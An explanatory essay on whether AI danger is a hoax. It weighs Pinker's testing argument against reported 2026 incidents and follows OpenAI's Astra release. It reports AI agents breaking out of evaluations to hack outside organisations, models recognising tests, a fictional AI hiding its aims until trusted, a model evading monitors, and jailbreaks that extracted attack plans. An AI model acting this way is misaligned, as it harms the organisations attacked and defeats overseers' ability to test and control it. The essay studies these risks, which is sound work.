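# Is the danger from AI real or a hoax? The case for dismissing it and the case for taking it seriously

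## What do people mean when they call AI danger a hoax?

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity are older than the technology. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected thinking machines to "take control" at some stage. Two terms are central to the present debate. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. That same month, other researchers dismissed the idea as science fiction because they thought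 human-level AI was a long way off.

"Hoax" is a harsher word than "science fiction" because it implies that someone is deceiving people on purpose. The word became central to American politics in September 2026.

### A week in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its chief rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

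Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies too weak for the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He described colleagues who see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported. He feared what the pressure would do next. His proposed remedies included a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

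The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom). He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

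Then on Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quoted his two reasons, which were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out long chains of actions on a computer with little supervision. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself.

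President Donald Trump replied on Monday 14 September with six posts on Truth Social. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote, describing the hoax as the claim that AI "is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World" while robots march into the cities. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) also quoted him calling this "even wilder" than the "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX", his name for the inquiry into his 2016 campaign, or the "Global Warming Scam". In another post he added his two impeachments to the list. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

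These comparisons mix accusations with a forecast. Trump regards the Russia inquiry and the impeachments as accusations that his opponents invented to hurt him. Global warming is a forecast that scientists draw from measurements, and a person can think it wrong without thinking that anybody made it up. It is hard to tell whether Trump thought the AI warnings were invented or just wrong. The comparisons are also poor evidence, because they persuade only readers who already agree with him about the other items. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* answered that none of those items was a hoax.

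On the Tuesday, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters that he took Trump's point to be that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Johnson said that the media and social media get "spun up" over some catastrophe, and everybody says that we will be dead in ten years.

That is a much smaller claim, and the people who set off the September alarm had not denied it. Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. If Hubinger's figure is only a little above 10%, it leaves a nearly 90% chance that humanity survives. Someone who put the risk at one in ten would agree with Johnson about the likely outcome and still find the risk intolerable. Johnson soon went beyond the smaller claim. *Mike Johnson Claims AI Doomsday Warnings Are a ‘Chinese Psyop’* (Bahney, 2026) reports that by 28 September he was calling the warnings Chinese propaganda to stop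 American development.

### Four claims under one word

Between them, Trump, Johnson and their allies made or implied several different claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The plainest meaning is that the reported events never happened. This is what "fake news" ordinarily means, and it is the easiest claim to check, because the companies with the most to lose have confirmed many of the reports. OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised three outside organisations during security tests (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). By mid-September, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, counted four companies hacked by Anthropic's agents and one hacked by Meta's. Futrelle also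 cited OpenAI's admissions about a German wiki and about RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry.

Some of the other reports have weaker evidence. Security researchers alleged raids on more than two dozen further sites, which OpenAI had not confirmed when Futrelle wrote. Even the RubyGems case is disputed. The researchers who uncovered it described some 2,000 malicious packages and an attempt to steal credentials, while OpenAI called its agents' actions "benign". It is therefore reasonable to doubt particular incidents, but doubting all of them means believing that rival companies confessed to break-ins that did not happen, in a year when both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Trump's own officials do not seem to believe that. In November his AI task force looked for ways to make critical industries, including banks and energy companies,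 report cyberattacks that use AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

Someone can accept that the events happened and still doubt the forecast, and most of the serious disagreement is about the forecast. The July attack showed that agents could leave a test and break into another company's systems, but not that they could seize the internet, let alone kill everyone. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, calls the risks overblown. Both can accept that the break-in happened, but they disagree about how far AI is from being able to take over and how fast it is advancing.

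Evidence on that comes from measurements of what AI can do and how quickly it improves, from the record of earlier alarms, and from how well defences hold. Hubinger's 10% is one well-placed person's judgement rather than a measurement, because there are no comparable cases from which to count how often AI destroys its makers. Amodei's forecast is easier to check because it has dates. His 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027. But he wrote "could be capable", so a year in which nothing happened would not refute him. A serious trial of what such a swarm can do would be a better test.

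A third claim is that the people who give the warnings have something to gain. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections, as *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported. Other sceptics suspect the companies of advertising how powerful their products are. This claim depends on who profits, and some of the evidence is on record in Coxon's case. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, which happens after six.

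Trump's version of the suspicion has its own problem. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in full by Stan (2026) in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. If regulation really would ruin them, they are warning against their own interest, which is normally a reason to believe a witness. People who dismiss the danger can have interests too. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* noted that the president had bought millions of dollars of stock in companies that pursue AI projects. A motive on either side is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

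The remaining claim is that the feared scenario could not happen, because engineers test a system before they release it. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave this argument its most developed form in 2018 and 2019. It makes no claim about anyone's motives, and a person could hold it while accepting every incident of the summer as a fault that testing found. But it depends on whether companies actually build and test AI in that order.

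### From training to release

A *model* is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and its *developer* is the company or institute that trains it. Work on a new model starts with *pretraining*. Engineers feed a huge amount of text and other data through a neural network, a web of numbers that software adjusts until the network predicts the data well. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* describes pretraining, Coxon's speciality, as the computationally intensive phase that gives the model its base of knowledge.

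A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Much of this training is *reinforcement learning*, or RL, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system marks the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever earned high marks. A model can earn high marks in ways that nobody wanted. Coxon ended his thread by asking his peers whether they wished to start a superintelligent RL run "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Such a run would start well before any customer used the product.

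Testing overlaps with all this. Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, measure a model's *capabilities*, meaning what it can do, and separately its behaviour, meaning what it tends to do. For a cybersecurity test, they typically put the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and have it try to break into practice targets. Developers compare some results with thresholds they set in advance. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. The developer normally reports its tests and its decision in a document called a *system card*. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates testing because it may change how the model behaves. Coxon told Axios that this had once sounded like science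 fiction and was now a routine part of the job.

*Internal use* means that the developer runs the model in training, in tests or in daily work such as writing code. It can begin long before outsiders get access. Amodei was describing internal use when he wrote of AI helping to build the next generation of AI. *Release* means that people outside the developer can use the model. A developer may release a model in steps, first to a few chosen customers and later to the public.

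At several points before release, a model is already running and may have tools and a network connection. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. "They test it first" can mean that companies test a model before the public gets it, or before it can act on anything outside the laboratory. Only the second would rule out harm from an unreleased model, and a developer has to run a model to test it.

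### Misuse, accident and loss of control

"AI danger" is as loose a phrase as "hoax". It covers at least three ways for things to go wrong.

In *misuse*, a person wants to do harm and the AI helps. In April 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for this and got round the safeguards of all four. Two of the chatbots produced plans for attacks with explosives and two gave information for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. A bomb squad commander and a grid expert confirmed that the material could be used in real attacks. This account comes from *Donald's AI Race Leaves America Exposed* by Mary Trump, the president's niece. Though she is a fierce critic of his, she acknowledges that much of the information was already online and that the chatbots' contribution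 was to assemble it quickly. All four chatbots were on general release, so misuse does not depend on anyone releasing an untested system.

In an *accident*, a mistake or a system failure causes damage without anyone intending it. *Loss of control* means that the AI acts in ways that the people responsible did not authorise and cannot readily stop. The cause researchers usually fear is *misalignment*, in which a system pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend. The OpenAI agents are an example of unintended means. As IBTimes UK noted, they were still working towards a testing objective that humans had set, but nobody had authorised their way of getting there. Neither this case nor Coxon's thread involved marching robots like Trump's. Coxon wrote of systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

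Real cases are hard to classify. The Anthropic break-ins began with an ordinary human mistake, a configuration error that gave the models internet access, but the models then used that access to compromise real organisations.

Any of the three can come in any size. In Amodei's scenario of a captured internet, the damage would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more, a historic disaster but far short of extinction. Trump's wording covered every size, since the hoax in his first post was AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad". Johnson's reading covered only extinction within ten years. Proof that extinction is impossible would show that Johnson was right, but it would not settle most of what Trump claimed.

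### Critics of doom who still see danger

Many of the people involved can't be sorted into those who believe in the danger and those who deny it. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, put the claim about motives bluntly when she told the public that it can't trust "anything these self-interested billionaires say". But in the same statement she said that people should believe the companies about one thing, that the technology is dangerous, and she demanded strict regulation.

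Fraternité's French-language opinion article *Le techno-utopisme de l'IA et les menaces apocalyptiques* describes the talk of superintelligence as a panic over a breakthrough that nobody has made, and a distraction from harm that technology companies already do. Yet it says the main threat to human existence is the spread of present-day systems, which it says do not deserve to be called intelligent. It also recalls that in October 2026 the security firm Wiz used AI tools to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the web. Developers quickly issued a repair, but hacking attempts multiplied once the flaws were public, and four European governments took some of their websites offline for a time, even though no AI had escaped its controls.

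People who worry about AI also hold mixed views. Despite his 10% estimate, Hubinger calls the risk from existing models low, and he has stayed at Anthropic, which he believes "is trying its best". Coxon shares his view of the danger but disagrees with him about whether to keep working despite it.

Trump does not completely deny the danger either. He told a technology summit by telephone that "the whole thing is a hoax", but in the same call he allowed that "we have to be careful". Two weeks later he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. On 6 November Ross Douthat of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked him whether he thought the risk was not real. Trump answered that it was "not nearly as real" as people in the industry say, and that it "can be managed", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). As proof, he said the Justice Department had warned the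 head of a big AI company, who was "doing something bad with AI", to get ready for jail. He named nobody, and SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“* noted that no one had publicly confirmed the story. Whether or not it is true, it describes a danger serious enough for prison. Trump also said he would work with Democrats to write AI oversight into law, provided that the United States did not fall far behind China.

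## Why would a catastrophe need an untested system to leave the laboratory?

Pinker made the testing argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and repeated it in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), an essay for *Possible Minds*, a collection inspired by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In the early 1950s Wiener had warned that a machine able to learn need not make the decisions its owners would have made. Pinker answered in the essay that such warnings leave out the norms and institutions that surround a machine.

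He had two fears in mind. One was that an AI would want to dominate people, a fear he attributed to confusing intelligence with ambition. The other was that an AI would carry out an order so literally that it caused a disaster. An AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town, and one told to make paper clips might turn everything within reach into paper clips, including human bodies.

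Pinker called the stories about literal-minded machines "self-refuting" because they require engineers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". He wrote that engineers develop real AI like any other technology, in small steps, testing it before putting it to use and continually adjusting it to make it work better and more safely.

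Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since developed the comparison with ordinary technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without resembling a separate species. On their view, AI can be very important and people can still control how they introduce it.

But "self-refuting" is too strong. A team can be brilliant at design and careless about tests without any contradiction, because skill and caution are different traits, and even a team with both can run out of time. At most, Pinker showed that the combination of brilliance and carelessness is unlikely. How unlikely depends on the institutions around the engineers, and most of his evidence is about those institutions.

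### What the accident record supports

At the start of the 20th century, Western societies tolerated very high rates of death and injury in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then studied the accident statistics and changed rules and designs. Pinker reports that death rates in all three have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of that century. He complains that people who predict an AI disaster write as if none of this had happened and engineers will "one morning" give untested machines control of the physical world.

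This is his best evidence, and it is a good reason to expect that societies will make AI safer as they learn how it fails. But engineers learned from counts of dead and injured people, and each improvement followed accidents that society survived and could study. The same method should work for AI failures that are frequent and limited in size, but it can't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to study it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that if superintelligence does threaten human survival, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

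Pinker also rightly gives governments part of the credit. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, wants the United States to treat AI models as it treats drugs. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give an independent authority strong statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he cites thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects, to argue against releasing products first and suing afterwards, which he says is what the big technology companies want.

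So the accident record comes largely from industries overseen by regulators with legal powers, whereas the safety accord that Trump signed with AI companies is voluntary. Someone reassured by Pinker's figures has a reason to want similar powers over AI, and less reason to expect the same results without them.

### Would a clever machine misread its orders?

The charge of self-refutation also concerns the machine. Pinker argued that a system able to transmute elements or rewire brains would not wreak havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In his view, weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not separate features that an engineer could forget to add, so a machine that knew enough to turn the planet into paper clips would also know that nobody had wanted that.

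This has held up well as a forecast about language. Today's chatbots usually interpret loosely worded requests correctly, which programs of the 2010s often did not. There is less reason now than in 2018 to worry about a machine taking words too literally.

Understanding an instruction is different from following it, however, and Pinker draws that distinction earlier in the same essay. In response to the fear of domination, he writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If so, a machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. Pinker uses this distinction to argue that a clever machine need not want power, so he can't ignore it when he argues that a clever machine will want what we meant.

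A defender of the argument could add that developers reward models for doing what people intend, and that a model that understands people well should be easier to train this way. That is plausible, but the reassurance then comes from the training and from tests of whether it worked, so the claim about misunderstanding is not enough by itself.

People who worry about misalignment also have a reason to expect trouble from harmless-looking orders. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so systems with very different goals may seek the same things, even if they don't want power for its own sake. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. One commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a self-described "huge fan" of Pinker's books, was sad that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew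 the idea. Instrumental convergence describes what would be useful to a planner, and it doesn't prove that any trained model plans that way. Still, it fits the July attack on Hugging Face better than a misheard order does, since OpenAI's agents were pursuing the objective of their test.

### The argument in five premises

Pinker did not lay out the testing argument step by step. He stated that engineers test a technology before they use it, and his remark about constant adjustment implies that they act on what they find. A reader has to supply the rest to reach the conclusion that a catastrophe is implausible. Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

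1. Developers test every system before they expose the outside world to it.
2. When the results are bad, they fix the system, restrict it or abandon it.
3. If a system is dangerous, the tests reveal the danger.
4. No system can do serious harm before its release.
5. All of this holds for every developer that is able to build a dangerous system.

The conclusion that no dangerous system gets the chance to cause a catastrophe follows from the premises. Suppose a developer builds a dangerous system. The developer tests it before release, and nothing terrible has happened by then. The tests reveal the danger, so the developer repairs the system or keeps it locked away. If every developer does this, no dangerous system gets out. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject at least one premise.

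A catastrophe could happen if even one premise is false. A company whose rival is about to launch might skip the tests that would have caught a problem, or find the problem and launch anyway. A more careful company might test for months and act on every result, but the model could recognise the tests and behave well until they end. Or the system might break out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, before the company decides whether to release it. And nine careful developers are little help if a tenth is reckless and has an equally powerful system.

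Some of these failures weaken the argument less than others. If one developer is reckless, the reasoning still applies to the rest, and their systems might help to defend everybody else. How reassuring that is depends on how many organisations can build something dangerous and how far ahead the careful ones are. If systems can do harm before release, the argument applies only to released products. Customers are unlikely to use a dangerous model, but anyone whose computers the model can reach from the laboratory may still be at risk.

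If companies skip tests or ignore the results, a regulator of the kind Hinton proposes could require the tests and block a release. Tests that miss the danger are a harder problem, because running more of them may only make a company more confident in a wrong answer. Releasing a system in stages would still offer some protection, provided the danger appeared in small ways first.

Few people would claim that any of the five premises is always true, so their combined probability matters. If a reader is 95% sure of each premise and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The remaining 23% is the chance that the argument fails to rule out a catastrophe, not the chance that one happens.

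The assumption of independence is doubtful here, because a company that tests thoroughly probably also acts on the results. That raises the figure, but a growing number of capable developers lowers it. If each of ten developers had a 95% chance of being careful, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were careful would be only about 60%.

The testing argument relies on a chain of assumptions, which is what Pinker has criticized in his opponents' arguments. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted his complaint that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He has a point about the longer stories of doom, since every extra step makes a story less likely, and the same is true of the testing argument.

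Pinker's argument is also narrower than people who call the danger a hoax would like, because it addresses a machine that destroys humanity through a blunder. A chatbot that helps an attacker plan a bombing is doing what its user asked, so it would pass a test of whether it understands its users. Developers can also test whether a chatbot gives dangerous help, but they would have to think of the misuse first, so it remains uncertain whether the tests would reveal the danger.

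### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

A related argument is that humanity would get many chances to stop. In Pinker's short version, even an AI with a will to power would be an "impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because it would need people to build its processors, power supply and robots. He allowed that one can always imagine a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", but said the answer to that threat is simply not to build one.

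Swoboda and colleagues, who are mostly philosophers, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral source. But it states the argument fairly, and more strongly than most newspapers do.

In their version, superintelligence is possible and its goals might conflict with human values, but it could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, fully automate the economy, and give the system access to weapons of mass destruction. Even then, they could switch it off. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so they are able to prevent the disaster.

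The fullest source for this argument is a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Blake Richards and three co-authors. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, as we depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to keep us alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company Alphabet, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI that was wiping them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 Schmidt was warning of an existential risk from AI, though mainly from people who might misuse it.

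Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, win people over with persuasive messages or fake identities, and break into military networks. It could also store copies of itself in many places and become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

This reply depends heavily on defining superintelligence as better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning. A reader who accepts that such a system could exist almost has to accept that people could not contain it. Pinker does not accept that it could exist. He thinks of intelligence as a collection of tools for particular problems, each limited by what its owner knows about the world. The dispute over the late checkpoints is therefore mostly about what an AI could become, which the paper does not settle.

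The paper is more persuasive about the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system at all. This checkpoint protects people only if they can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and can agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they can do either. New abilities have surprised the developers of large models, and tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but wrong explanations. Without clear evidence of danger, companies under competitive pressure have a reason to play it down. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues ask why the same companies would hold back later, when they have more money at stake.

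The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) noted that OpenAI had withheld its latest model because of safety concerns. So a leading company can stop at a checkpoint even when it has a great deal to lose. But OpenAI stopped at release, after it had built the model. Its decision also did not bind its competitors, as an agreement could.

Checkpoints show only that people *could* prevent a disaster. Most of those who sound the alarm believe this too, or they would have no reason to campaign. The testing argument goes further and claims that people *will* prevent it, because testing is what engineers do. "Don't build one" fits neither claim neatly, because it can be read as a forecast or as advice. The forecast is reassuring, but the advice is close to the temporary ban that Coxon proposed.

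### Do safeguards need someone to worry first?

Pinker objects that people argue for AI safety by imagining a machine with no safeguards, showing that it would be a disaster, and concluding that the world needs safeguards. In his view, engineers were going to add safeguards anyway, so nobody would have built the machine these arguments describe. The same method could make any technology look dangerous, as when someone imagines a car without brakes, which nobody sells.

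Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answers that safeguards exist only if someone worries early enough to build them. Cars have brakes because people thought about stopping before they drove fast. On this view, describing an AI without safeguards is an ordinary part of engineering, because engineers have to imagine how a design might fail before anybody relies on it.

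Pinker's history fits Russell's answer well. Somebody had to look at the accident figures, decide that the deaths were avoidable and press for new rules. In the same essay, Pinker says that political freedom does not take care of itself and depends on ideas, norms and institutions. The same should be true of safety. Pointing out dangers is part of a culture of safety, so people would weaken that culture if they stopped doing it because they thought the culture already protected them.

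Pinker's better objection is that some warnings do harm. In *Enlightenment Now* he wrote of a "drumbeat of doom" and asked why anyone would make sacrifices for a world that is finished anyway. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* disputes the phrase but quotes the survey he relied on, which asked people in four English-speaking countries about the future in 2013. A majority of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world looks so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

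That finding should bother anyone who wants to frighten the public into action. But it is weak evidence that warnings cause the apathy, because gloomy people may simply agree with gloomy statements. It also comes from polling people about the future in general, whereas an engineer who hears that a test environment might leak has something definite to fix. Pinker's objection is therefore weaker against warnings about a specific failure and its remedy than against vague predictions of doom.

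### Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate "anywhere, anytime". He had grown tired of Pinker's posts about people who fear AI. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence but repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns our bodies into paper clips. In the subtitle, he conceded that the dangers of AI are real and suggested that "doomerism" may be counterproductive.

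More importantly, Pinker also reportedly admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release came from the same group that had been warning about the danger. These remarks appear in IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a report by the technology site The Decoder, so their substance is safer to rely on than their exact wording.

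Pinker treated it as a settled fact about modern engineering that developers test a system before exposing the world to it and act on bad results. If the account is right, the admission about recklessness undercuts both premises. It does not affect the other premises, because a reckless release does not show whether good tests would have found the danger, or whether a system can do harm before anyone releases it.

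Pinker could still defend his conclusion by arguing that a company might be careless with a chatbot that could embarrass it but much more careful with a system that could kill people, because more is at stake. Swoboda and colleagues expect companies to be less careful with the highest-stakes systems, because those systems also promise the most money. Neither view follows from the engineers being clever. The dispute is about how companies behave under pressure, and their record can help settle it.

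In 2019, Pinker was calm partly because of the state of the technology. He described each AI system as an "idiot savant" that could do little beyond the task it was set up for, and noted that none had made a move towards taking over the laboratory. That was a fair description at the time, but it was a reason for calm only as long as AI stayed roughly as it was.

According to IT之家, Pinker now recommends careful safety engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control, and he takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack proper constraints. These recommendations are sensible, but they change his argument. In 2019 he described engineers as already having a safety culture, which let him predict that catastrophe was unlikely. In 2026 he was recommending that culture to companies that had turned out to lack some of it, so it can't support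 his prediction until they adopt it.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) responds to Pinker's view of intelligence by arguing that each generation of GPT models has been smarter than the last and that nobody has a good reason to say where this will stop. If models keep improving, a test that suited an earlier model may be too easy for its successor, so a developer has to show again with each generation that the tests can still reveal the danger.

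Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with a scene from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write in 2025. In one of the forecast's two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons. Pinker presents this as an example of the doom he rejects.

But the engineers in that story do test their machine. In Pinker's own summary, the AI bides its time until "it looks like alignment was solved", and acts only after people have come to trust it. The story avoids the mistake he mocked in 2019, because it works even with diligent engineers if their tests miss the deception. A reader may still find it far-fetched, because it needs a machine that can hide its aims from people who are looking for them. To answer it, Pinker would have to argue that good tests would catch such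 a machine, or that developers are unlikely to produce one.

The later coverage moved away from testing. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, interviewed Pinker for a podcast on 27 November. According to its description, the episode covers whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what superintelligence means and where estimates of extinction come from. On the same day Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, imagined the novelist Ayn Rand as referee between Alexander and Pinker. Her Rand finds that both men think AI is dangerous and want regulation, that neither wants a ban, and that they disagree only about the nature of the machine.

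The joke is nearly right. Pinker and Alexander differ on policy, since Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down as well as better safety research. But they agree on more than their tone suggests, which makes it harder to cite Pinker as proof that the danger is a hoax.

Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the idea of superintelligence as firmly as Pinker does. But he blames the harms he sees on "reckless experiments" by companies chasing it, and thinks they could avoid those harms by acting more responsibly and concentrating on useful products. He doubts the doom scenarios without trusting the developers, so his scepticism does not depend on the testing argument.

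The Korea Times is more confident about safety engineering. Its editorial says that the rogue AI incidents of 2026 came less from mysterious new abilities than from flaws in oversight and engineering, which companies can reduce with known security practices. It recommends standard sandbox controls and continuous monitoring of the models' behavior. It also points out that newer models, though more capable, often do better than older ones on safety benchmarks.

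An ordinary flaw is easier to fix than a mysterious one, which is a reason not to panic. But Swoboda and colleagues identify a weakness in arguments that trace AI risk to human failings. Almost any technological harm can be traced to somebody's mistake, so finding one is little evidence about whether people will avoid the next. The remedies were already standard practice in computer security before the break-ins. If they would have prevented those incidents, then some of the most skilled AI developers had the right safeguards available and did not apply them well enough.

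## Do developers test their systems, and do they act on the results?

The first two premises of the testing argument are that developers test a system before they release it and that they act on bad results. OpenAI's release of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good case for checking both, because the company published what it was doing as it went along.

OpenAI made its decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy that sets safety precautions according to the risks a model presents. The framework ranks dangerous abilities by level, with Critical above High. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-day* flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on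 a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

### Twenty-seven days from warning to release

OpenAI was still testing Astra on 6 August when its staff concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. So OpenAI acted when the danger was only a possibility, which is more than the second premise requires.

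Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Because a model with a perfect score could have seen the answers in training, the developer's staff built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra did far better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser as soon as the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

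On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. It described two dangers to guard against, one of which was a criminal using the model. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts crafted to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, so OpenAI added further filters and stricter limits for risky accounts.

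The other danger was that the model would take unauthorised action by itself. Staff took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and planted bait that gave a model the chance to try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first offered its most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might block other users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that cared only about sales would not have accepted that risk.

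The case supports Pinker, at least for one developer and one model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at hiding its reasoning from OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Despite this bad result, OpenAI released Astra because other tests showed it breaking rules less often than Sol. The decision may have been right, but test results rarely all agree, and somebody has to weigh them. Here, OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and it stood to earn money from deciding that they were.

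### The version that OpenAI held back

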